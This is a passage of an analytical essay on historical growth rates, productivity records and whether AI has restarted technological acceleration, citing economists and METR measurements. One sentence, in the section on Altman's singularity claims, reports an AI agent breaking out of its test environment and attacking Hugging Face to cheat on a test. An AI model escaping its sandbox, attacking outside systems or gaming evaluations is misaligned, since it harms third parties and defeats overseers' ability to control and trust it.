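One country's departure need not matter if the feedback depends on the number of inventors worldwide. But most inventions came from a few rich countries, as Alexander says, and most of the population growth between 1900 and 1960 took place elsewhere. Kremer's model treats an unschooled farmer and a laboratory engineer as equally likely to invent something, which is a reasonable simplification for the Stone Age but a poor one for 1950.

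Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person has grown at a constant rate for 150 years in the countries at the technological frontier. If that rate tracks the progress of technology, the acceleration ended around 1870. World output could still have accelerated until the 1960s, because population growth was speeding up and poorer countries were adopting existing machines. Western Europe and Japan were also rebuilding after the war and could copy American methods instead of inventing their own. The doubling between 1960 and 1975 may have been so fast because several temporary causes of growth coincided.

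Davidson's explanation is close to Alexander's. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output could increase labour, capital and technology together, and growth accelerated. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer increased labour. On this view, growth stopped accelerating first in the frontier countries because their birth rates fell first, and the rest of the world followed.

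### A change that happened once

Steady growth may also be normal for an economy, and the long acceleration may have been a single change from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition" of this kind. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a similar alternative, in which history consists of a few "growth modes", such as foraging, farming and industry, each with its own growth rate.

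If this is right, no long-running acceleration broke off in 1960. The change to industrial growth began in Britain, spread for two centuries, and was nearly complete in the richer countries by the 1960s. Both accounts fit the figures since then equally well. They differ on the centuries before 1700, when growth crept upwards in Alexander's account and stayed roughly flat between changes of mode in the other. The estimates for that period are too poor to settle it, though Yakovenko's fit, which shows a slight acceleration from 3000 BC, favours Alexander's account a little.

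Neither account rules out faster growth in future. According to Cold Takes, a history of separate modes would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century. Christiano, whose ideas Alexander was developing, never regarded the slowdown as permanent. He argued that extending forty years of slowing growth into the indefinite future is more speculative than expecting a much longer trend to resume. In his example, the economy doubles over the 20 years to 2025, then in ten years, then in five, and by 2043 it is doubling in six months. He said he had little idea whether the change would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

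A ten-year doubling requires growth of about 7% a year. The reader who pointed out the falling growth rate also noted that the accounting firm PwC and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had made long-range forecasts in which growth kept declining. Such forecasts would probably miss a turning point because they mostly extend recent trends, but a curve drawn through medieval estimates is not a much better way to find one.

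### Turning money into researchers

Alexander concluded that the acceleration ended because extra wealth no longer produced more researchers, but he added that artificial intelligence might change this. A society could spend its extra wealth on more AI systems, which would do more research and so produce more wealth. This could happen even if the systems were not much more intelligent than people, as long as the amount of research they did grew with the money spent on them. Hyperbolic growth would then be "back on", in his words, until something else ran short.

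Davidson found that a wide range of economists' models predict explosive growth if capital, such as computers running AI, can substitute very effectively for human labour. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months.

In the comments on Alexander's essay, a reader who worked on energy storage said that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did any research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted this would be enough to bring back hyperbolic growth. He replied that if one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, giving the same researcher a second one won't triple it.

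## Which record of change should set the date

Most of the rival dates come from different records of change. Slate Star Codex used world economic output, Modis used a list of milestones, and Huebner counted innovations per person. Nobody has used such a record to argue for 1945, but the history of American productivity could be used that way.

Economists calculate the growth of total factor productivity by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, weighted at about 70% and 30%, from the growth of output. In *Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2017) calculates that American output grew by 2.87% a year between 1929 and 1941, while labour and capital together grew by only 0.07%. The other 2.8 percentage points came from people getting more out of the same hours and machines. New technology is the main reason they could,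 but the remainder also includes better management, new roads and any errors in the other figures.

### The special century

Robert Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century. In 1870 most Americans did hard manual work and lit their homes with flames. By 1970 homes had electric light, appliances and colour television, and life expectancy at birth had risen from 45 to 72. Gordon credits a cluster of inventions from the late 19th century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Many of their benefits, like that of getting running water at home, could come only once.

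The table gives his annual growth rates. The total factor productivity figures are his averages, as quoted in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017).

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 0.46% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 1.89% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | 0.64% |

Education and extra machinery contributed about the same amount to growth in each period, so nearly all of the faster growth in the middle period shows up in total factor productivity. Prospect magazine describes Gordon's chart by decade as climbing from 1900 to almost 3.5% a year by 1950, then declining unsteadily. The slowdown was interrupted once, between 1994 and 2004, when offices replaced paper and filing cabinets with computers and output per hour grew by 2.26% a year. Growth then slowed again, to 0.97% a year between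 2006 and 2016, according to Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*.

A peak in the 1940s is the best numerical support for a date near 1945, and it is strong evidence against 1918. Gordon quotes the economist Solomon Fabricant, who wrote in 1961 that "the change in trend that came after World War I", by which he meant an improvement, was among the most interesting facts in the productivity figures. American productivity began its fastest half-century around the time Shalizi says the great transformation ended.

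### The Depression or the war

Gordon and Field agree that American productivity grew exceptionally fast in the second quarter of the 20th century but disagree about which half of that period had the faster growth. In Gordon's chart, total factor productivity grows by about 1.8% a year in the 1930s and 3.4% in the 1940s. He argues that factories learned to work more efficiently under the pressure of war production and kept what they had learned. The number of machine tools in American industry also doubled between 1940 and 1945.

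Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that the leap came before the war, between 1929 and 1941. People mostly remember those years for unemployment, which lowers output but doesn't stop engineers from finding better ways to produce things. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) lists three causes. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, and could then move into better-planned, single-storey buildings. Employment in industrial research rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. Governments built highways, bridges, dams and hundreds of airports, which made trucking and distribution more efficient. Field also cites Alfred Kleinknecht's list of major innovations between 1850 and 1969, which doesn't rely on productivity figures and peaks in the 1930s.

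Much of the gap between the two economists' estimates comes from a single year. Gordon divides the period at 1940, when almost 15% of American workers were unemployed, and Field divides it at 1941, when just under 10% were. Measured productivity falls in a slump, because firms can't shed buildings and machines as fast as they lose orders, and it rebounds in a recovery. Dividing at 1940 counts a year of rapid recovery in the 1940s instead of the 1930s. Output grew by 1.64% a year from 1929 to 1940, but by 2.87% a year from 1929 to 1941.

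| Estimate of total factor productivity growth per year | 1930s | 1940s | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's chart, as Field reads it | 1.8% (1930–40) | 3.4% (1940–50) | – |
| Field | 3.29% (1929–41) | 1.80% (1941–48) | – |
| Field, with Gordon's figures for capital | 2.81% (1929–41) | 1.69% (1941–48) | – |
| Bakker and colleagues | 1.86% (1929–41) | – | 1.98% (1948–60), 2.21% (1960–73) |

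Field's argument is stronger. Growth rates mean little unless the first and last years are at similar points in the business cycle, and 1940 and 1950 are not. But his figure of 3.29% is less secure than it looks, because about half a percentage point of it is a correction for the unemployment that remained in 1941, and he bases that correction on his own rule of thumb.

Field (2023) also found, in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, that productivity fell in manufacturing, where wartime lessons should have helped most. It fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, and by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. American factories built about 276,000 aircraft between 1942 and 1945. They got much faster at building each model, but most of the models went out of production in 1945. The country never needed such numbers again in peacetime, and the total production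 run of the B-52 bomber was 742.

The figures for the war years are shaky because they depend on what a weapon was worth. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. It flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin, but nobody can say whether it was three times as good. Government statisticians avoided the question by assuming that munitions prices had stayed flat. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, therefore relies on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, and notes that Gordon remains unconvinced. Nicholas Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, also finds Gordon's wartime leap "not persuasive", though he accepts that productivity growth peaked in the middle half of the century.

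Bakker and colleagues raise a more serious problem for both men. High school enrolment among Americans aged 14 to 17 rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. An hour of work by a better-educated person is a larger input, so growth that comes from schooling should not count as growth from technology. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the quality of American labour improved by 0.8% a year between 1899 and 1941, compared with about 0.3% in earlier estimates. Labour has a 70% weight in the calculation, so the extra half point lowers estimated growth in total factor productivity by about 0.35 percentage points a year.

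After this correction and several others, the 1930s no longer come first. Growth was a little faster from 1948 to 1960 and faster again from 1960 to 1973, which fits an end date of about 1960. The reviewer of Gordon's book in The New York Review of Books put together another series, which rises fairly smoothly, with no special surge in the Depression or the war, and drops sharply after 1970. Every version of the record has the slowdown after about 1970, but the versions differ over which of the preceding four decades was the fastest, and a date of 1945 depends on that.

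### What productivity leaves out

Output figures leave out many improvements because nobody charges for them or because price statistics don't capture them. The New York Review of Books gives the example of lighting a room for 50,000 hours, which takes about 50 old-fashioned bulbs and costs about $350 with the electricity. One LED bulb does the same for $35. Statisticians add the LED to their price index as though a dollar spent on it bought no more light than before, so the tenfold gain is missing from the output figures.

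GDP per head also leaves out better health. It doesn't rise if people live twenty years longer on the same yearly income. Crafts put a value on falling death rates and added it to GDP per head. According to Gordon, this tripled the growth rate both from 1900 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1950. Gordon believes the official figures left out more before 1970 than after it, because running water, indoor toilets and the control of infectious disease all came in the earlier period. If he is right, a full measure of living standards would show a larger slowdown and strengthen the case for a date before 1960. His view is plausible for health, but harder to judge for the things people now get free on their phones, because they have no price.

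A second gap in the case for 1945 is that it leaves out the rest of the world. In *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2015) compared thirteen countries and found one big wave of productivity growth and a much smaller one, which came from computers. The big wave reached the United States between the wars, but it reached Western Europe and Japan only after 1945, when they rebuilt their industries with American technology. Productivity growth then fell in the United States in 1969 and in the euro area in 1974. A French or Japanese economist using the same method would not have picked 1945, because the fastest growth in those countries began around then.

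The wave also came long after the inventions behind it. Bergeaud and colleagues stress how slowly new technology spread, and Field's electric motors are a good example, because power stations had been running since the 1880s. Productivity shows when inventions produced economic gains, so a peak in the 1930s or 1940s is consistent with Smil's view that invention itself peaked in the 1880s.

### Equal steps

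Growth may also be better measured in absolute amounts than in percentages. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) finds that total factor productivity grows by the same amount each year. If so, falling growth rates need no special explanation, because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

In Philippon's model, the size of the step changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. On this reading, American technology last sped up around 1930 and has neither accelerated nor slowed down since, which differs from all the other accounts. A writer at The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, found the evidence for the 20th century compelling but pointed out that a single straight line doesn't fit longer periods. Philippon deals with this by joining several lines, which is reasonable as a description, but a model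 that allows for three past jumps can't rule out a fourth.

### More researchers for the same growth

Slate Star Codex assumed that discoveries get harder, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), measured how much harder. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the American economy as a whole, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

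They found the same pattern in particular fields.

- **Chips.** The number of components on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
- **Crops.** Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled after 1960. Research on them grew between threefold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on what counts as research.
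- **Medicine.** In 1985 each published clinical trial on cancer went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 it was just over one year. Before 1985, however, the figure had been rising.

The cancer figures show that research productivity can recover for a while when a field opens up. The 41-fold fall in research productivity also depends on measuring growth in percentages. If growth should be measured in absolute steps, as Philippon thinks, and those steps have stayed the same size since 1930, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 23.

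In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet had reached a similar view without the data. He imagined a field with a fixed stock of possible discoveries that vary in difficulty and importance. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each takes the best discoveries left. In his simulation, the first researcher made a contribution worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. The decline follows from the assumption that the stock is fixed. Chollet admitted that new fields keep opening, but assumed that they too become harder to find.

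Fabius Maximus' *Prepare for the next singularity. It will change everything* uses a chart from Bloom and colleagues as evidence that the age of rapid change is over: "We press the gas pedal ever harder, but the car does not accelerate." The blog post dates the end of the industrial revolution to the First World War, although it says productivity growth on the chart peaked in the 1940s. It attributes the gap to benefits that kept arriving for decades after the inventions had stopped.

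Bloom and colleagues' findings explain why growth might slow, but they can't show when. Research productivity has been falling for as long as they can measure it, including during the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Progress can still hold steady or accelerate if the number of researchers rises fast enough.

According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth accelerates towards infinity if the sum of two quantities, r and d, is greater than 1. The first, r, measures how much productivity grows as the number of researchers grows. The paper uses a value of about 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues, which means that productivity can keep growing by about 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. With this value, each doubling of productivity requires almost nine times as many researchers if it is to take no longer than the last. The second quantity, d, measures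 how much output rises when society expands every input that it can buy more of with its extra wealth. If r is 0.32, d must be above about 0.68 to meet the condition.

The demographic transition looks decisive in these terms. Before it, labour and capital both grew with wealth, and only land kept d a little below 1, so d + r was comfortably above 1. After it, only capital grew with wealth, so d fell to about 0.3 and the sum to about 0.62. The r value of 0.32 comes from 20th-century America, so applying it to the Middle Ages is questionable, but r would have to be very much smaller to bring the earlier sum below 1.

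### Papers and patents that disrupt less

Researchers might also be producing less original work. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) argued this in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, using data on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure depends on what later authors cite. Later authors tend to cite a discovery without its sources if it replaces earlier work, and together with its sources if it only adds to that work.

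The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that within five years six papers cite a discovery but not its sources, four cite both, and ten cite only the sources. The score is six minus four, divided by the total of twenty, which is 0.1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The average for patents fell by about 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

Kurzweil's opponents quickly cited this. Curmedgeon's Corner, a column in the magazine *Aporia*, contrasted it with his charts of rising patent numbers and added that innovations per head have also been falling.

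But the fall in the scores may come largely from gaps in the data. A paper with no recorded sources gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the data can't show later papers citing its sources too. Such papers are far more common among the older entries, often only because the database is missing their references. When Vincent Holst and colleagues removed them in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), most of the decline went away. The patent data similarly leave out references to patents granted before 1976, so a patent from 1980 seems to have hardly any predecessors.

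Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even without those papers. They may be right that some of the decline is real, but the steep curve that made the study famous is not good evidence. They had also reported that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same from decade to decade. The average fell because the number of ordinary papers grew, much as Huebner's rate fell because population grew. A steady number of breakthroughs is neither acceleration nor decline. The series for papers also begins in 1945, so it couldn't show an earlier peak.

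### An acceleration that starts in 1950

Environmental historians call the decades since about 1950 the Great Acceleration, which begins just when the acceleration ends in the rival accounts. *The Trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Will Steffen and colleagues, 2015) contains 24 charts covering 1750 to 2010. Half show human activity, such as energy use, fertiliser use, travel and population, and half show its effects on the planet. Most of the lines rise slowly for two centuries, then steeply from around 1950.

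The contradiction mostly disappears when the same figures appear both as percentages and as amounts. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Measure | 1950 | 1970 | 2010 | Growth per year, 1950–70 | Growth per year, 1970–2010 | Added per year, 1950–70 | Added per year, 1970–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2.5 billion | 3.7 billion | 7.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% | 60 million | 80 million |
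| Energy use (exajoules) | 100 | 230 | 550 | 4% | 2% | 6.5 | 8 |
| Fertiliser (tonnes) | 14 million | 66 million | 170 million | 8% | 2% | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Foreign visits by tourists | 25 million | 166 million | 950 million | 10% | 4% | 7 million | 20 million |

All four growth rates fell after 1970, while the amounts added each year rose or, for fertiliser, stayed level. Environmental historians have good reason to care about amounts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere equally whether emissions are growing by 5% or 1%, and the effect of nitrogen on a river depends on how many kilograms reach it. Measured by amounts, the period after 1950 is unlike any before it.

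The historians who see a beginning around 1950 are also right that growth sped up then in percentage terms. World energy use had grown by less than 2% a year in the first half of the century, and then grew by 4%. But this faster growth lasted only about a quarter of a century and was over by the early 1970s. The economists who see an end are describing the close of the same period.

These charts are also a poor record of invention. In 1913, Carl Bosch's company opened the first factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and most of the nitrogen fertiliser on the chart comes from that process.

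### Computing power per dollar

The record of computing best fits an accelerando. According to Kurzweil's 2001 essay, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. By these figures, the growth rate itself rose for most of a century. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus instead found little progress before a sharp break around the Second World War. He estimated that computing had improved by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since people did it by hand.

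This makes 1945 look like a starting point. One of that year's inventions was an electronic computer, and computing then grew faster than any technology in the case for an early end ever had. But the doubling time did not keep shrinking. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems run on, from 2006 to 2021 and found that the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. If their estimate and Kurzweil's are both roughly right, the growth rate stopped rising around 2000 and then fell by more than half. The two estimates cover different kinds of machine, so the date could easily be off by several years.

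Growth at that pace is still enormous, and Kurzweil's forecasts depend only on growth being fast. But however fast a technology improves, it affects the economy only in proportion to how much people use it. For example, computers doubled in power every year or two throughout the long slowdown in American productivity growth after 1970.

### The records side by side

The table gives the period in which the growth rate, or the rate of events, stopped rising in each record from earlier sections.

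| Record | Stopped rising | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations per head (Huebner) | 1845–73 | An end well before 1918 |
| US total factor productivity (Field) | 1930s | Shortly before 1945 |
| US total factor productivity (Gordon) | 1940s | 1945 |
| US total factor productivity (Bakker and colleagues) | 1960–73 | About 1960 |
| Productivity in Western Europe and Japan (Bergeaud and colleagues) | Between 1945 and 1974 | About 1960 |
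| World output | 1960–75 | About 1960 |
| World population | 1960s | About 1960 |
| Energy and fertiliser | 1960s | About 1960; in yearly amounts, an acceleration from 1950 |
| Computing power per dollar | About 2000 | Early 21st century |
| Milestones (Modis) | 1990s, unless AI counts as a milestone | Early 21st century |
| Research productivity (Bloom and colleagues) | Falling since the 1930s | None, but it helps to explain a slowdown |
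| Disruptive papers (Park and colleagues) | Falling since 1945, but disputed | None |

No entry in the middle column is "not yet". Measured in yearly amounts, world output and computing power per dollar would both be "not yet", because their yearly gains still tend to be larger than ever before. The records that cover the whole world cluster around the 1960s, but they are not independent. More people use more energy and produce more output, so when population growth slows, growth in energy use and output slows too.

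No record peaks in 1918. People who favour that date rely on a judgement about how deeply life had changed, which no growth rate can confirm or refute. Only one record, from one country, supports 1945, and only in some versions. A date of about 1960 has the most support if the question is how fast technology and its products spread through the world, but much less as a date for invention.

Agreeing on a record would not end the argument. Gordon, Field, and Bakker and colleagues all study American productivity, but they place its peak growth up to thirty years apart because they compare different years and treat education differently. Better data could narrow that gap, but Philippon and Gordon could accept every figure in the series and still disagree about whether progress has slowed, because Philippon looks at absolute increases and Gordon at percentages.

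Gordon expects slow growth to continue because the great inventions can't happen twice, and he forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. Field's account of the 1930s gives a reason to doubt such forecasts, because few people living through the Depression noticed that productivity was growing unusually fast. Economists took more than sixty years to argue that it had been the fastest growth of the century.

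## Whether artificial intelligence has restarted the acceleration

Scott Alexander thought growth could speed up again if money could buy AI systems that do research. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that something even larger had begun. Measurements from inside the AI laboratories partly support their claim, but American economic data so far do not. Output per hour in the United States is still growing more slowly than it did on average between 1920 and 1970.

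### What Altman and Musk mean by the word

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He was describing a gradual change. People were already using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still ran the process. He expected each wonder to become routine soon after it arrived, and thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge had used the black hole to argue that nobody can see past the singularity, but Altman described life after it in some detail. He also forecast that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, which has come true.

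Altman also called progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Every point on an exponential looks like that, so the curve's appearance is no reason to date the takeoff to 2025. The neuroscientist Anil Seth cites the same property to dispute Altman's claim in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, and he thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

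In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that if the change is as gradual as Altman says, people could take each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. In that case, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his claim.

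Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, had been saying much the same since January. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as saying in the summer: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) quotes a post of 22 November in which he wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". According to srmanuel's forum post *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), Musk also welcomed people to the singularity that day because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. Musk seems to mean that machines now outperform people. In his posts he does not mention machines improving themselves, which Good and Vinge considered the cause of the break.

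Other heads of AI laboratories are more careful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", a more modest claim because exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

### One test and two verdicts

Most critics apply a stricter definition. A University of Sydney article disputing Altman's claim says the singularity requires both a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence greater than human intelligence.

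AI has met the first condition only in part. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centres. The business writer Hoque writes in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, "Remove the humans, and the improvement stops." The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but says the models don't keep learning as they work. He compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

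On the second condition, the psychologist Gary Marcus told Live Science that the idea that AI had surpassed human experts at everything was "laughable". He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten tasks that a machine with general human ability should manage, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays, writing legal briefs with no invented cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but the proof is surely in that class. It doesn't show that AI can write the screenplays or briefs, and Marcus is right that the older definition requires all of the tasks.

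Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that two South African experts accepted the same test for a singularity but disagreed on whether AI had passed it. Both of the Sydney conditions can be met to varying degrees, so two people can apply them to the same machines and still disagree about whether those machines meet them.

The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft objected that poor network security was to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that people have always used tools to make better tools. He is probably right about the security. But Kurzweil argues that technology accelerates because people use tools to make better tools, so the long history of this practice is not an argument against an acceleration now.

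Whether the acceleration has restarted is a narrower question than whether the singularity has begun, and it is easier to answer by measurement. The rate of change could rise without a singularity in the Sydney sense, and such a singularity could arrive with no visible rise in the rate, at least for a while.

### Task lengths that double faster

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

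METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that task lengths had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold growth a year. They now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. This is an acceleration in the strict sense because the growth rate itself has risen, whereas a steady doubling, however fast, would only be exponential growth.

The shorter doubling time has held up under checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

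The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If he is right, the chart overstated the models' progress through the easier range and understates their progress since.

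Like METR's chart, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to faster progress. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. One was a hyperbola, which they labelled a "singularity" model.

Two straight lines fitted the three measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The evidence in April therefore favoured a single change of pace over a pace that keeps rising, but it did not rule out a rising pace, because several curves that bend upwards fitted almost as well.

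All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and a laboratory can train a model on millions of attempts. The fourth measure, in which models had only five tries and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. METR found a similar divide when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

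Ordinary work seems to be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual ones and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it appears to, because it is about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam's more serious point is that the gap was widening, because task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

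Mathematics has so far produced the most spectacular results. Apart from the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI announced in the summer that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Mathematicians need no laboratories, factories or patients, so faster thinking leads directly to faster results. But famous open problems have accumulated over more than a century, and clearing that backlog would produce a burst of discoveries even if new ones then came no faster than before.

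### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Good's sequence of machines designing machines needs AI to speed up AI research, and the best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code in May 2026 and more than 90% in September. By Anthropic's estimate, which relies on ratings by its models, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it.

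A company can produce a great deal of code without learning much, so METR spent several months investigating how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that the models have improved at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

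Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The factor of two also depends on an index of ability that has no natural unit, a problem Walsh had already raised about measuring machine intelligence.

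The figures from Anthropic differ greatly in size, although they don't all cover the same period.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | More than 45-fold |
| Speed-up of their own work, as staff informally estimate it | About 12-fold |
| Pace at which the models improve | About 2-fold |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a large increase in labour might produce such a small increase in progress. She starts from the two sources of better models: better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from methods, so they have to improve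 three times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling progress without more computing power for experiments then takes nine times as much labour. Her full range is four to nine times, but she settles on roughly ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. That is close to what the staff report.

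On the same assumptions, raising overall progress to four times the original rate would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labour. This may be possible, since a company can run more copies of an AI system far more easily than it can hire people. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her arithmetic, the labour needed for each further doubling of the rate rises steeply if computing power does not grow faster too.

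Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied economists' models of explosive growth, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A doubling rules out a shortage of computing power holding research back from the start, but the shortage could still take effect later. He also attributes some of the faster progress to a new training method that happened to work well, and such luck may not recur.

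The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, drew the bolder conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the participating forecasters now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the same shift among experts. The forecasters' main evidence is the estimated speed-up at a single laboratory, so their forecast and METR's investigation should not count as independent evidence.

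### A fast quarter and a building boom

The American economy grew at a high annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. If the next three quarters come in at annual rates of 1%, 2% and 1.5%, growth over the four quarters will be about 2.2%, which is ordinary.

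Output per hour is a better guide to technology than total output, which also rises when people work more hours or build more machines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter.

| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% |
| 1994–2004 | 2.26% |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

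The latest figure for productivity growth is about twice the rate of the worst recent decade. But it is slightly below the rate during the computer boom of 1994–2004 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growth has recovered, but it is not accelerating in the most recent figures.

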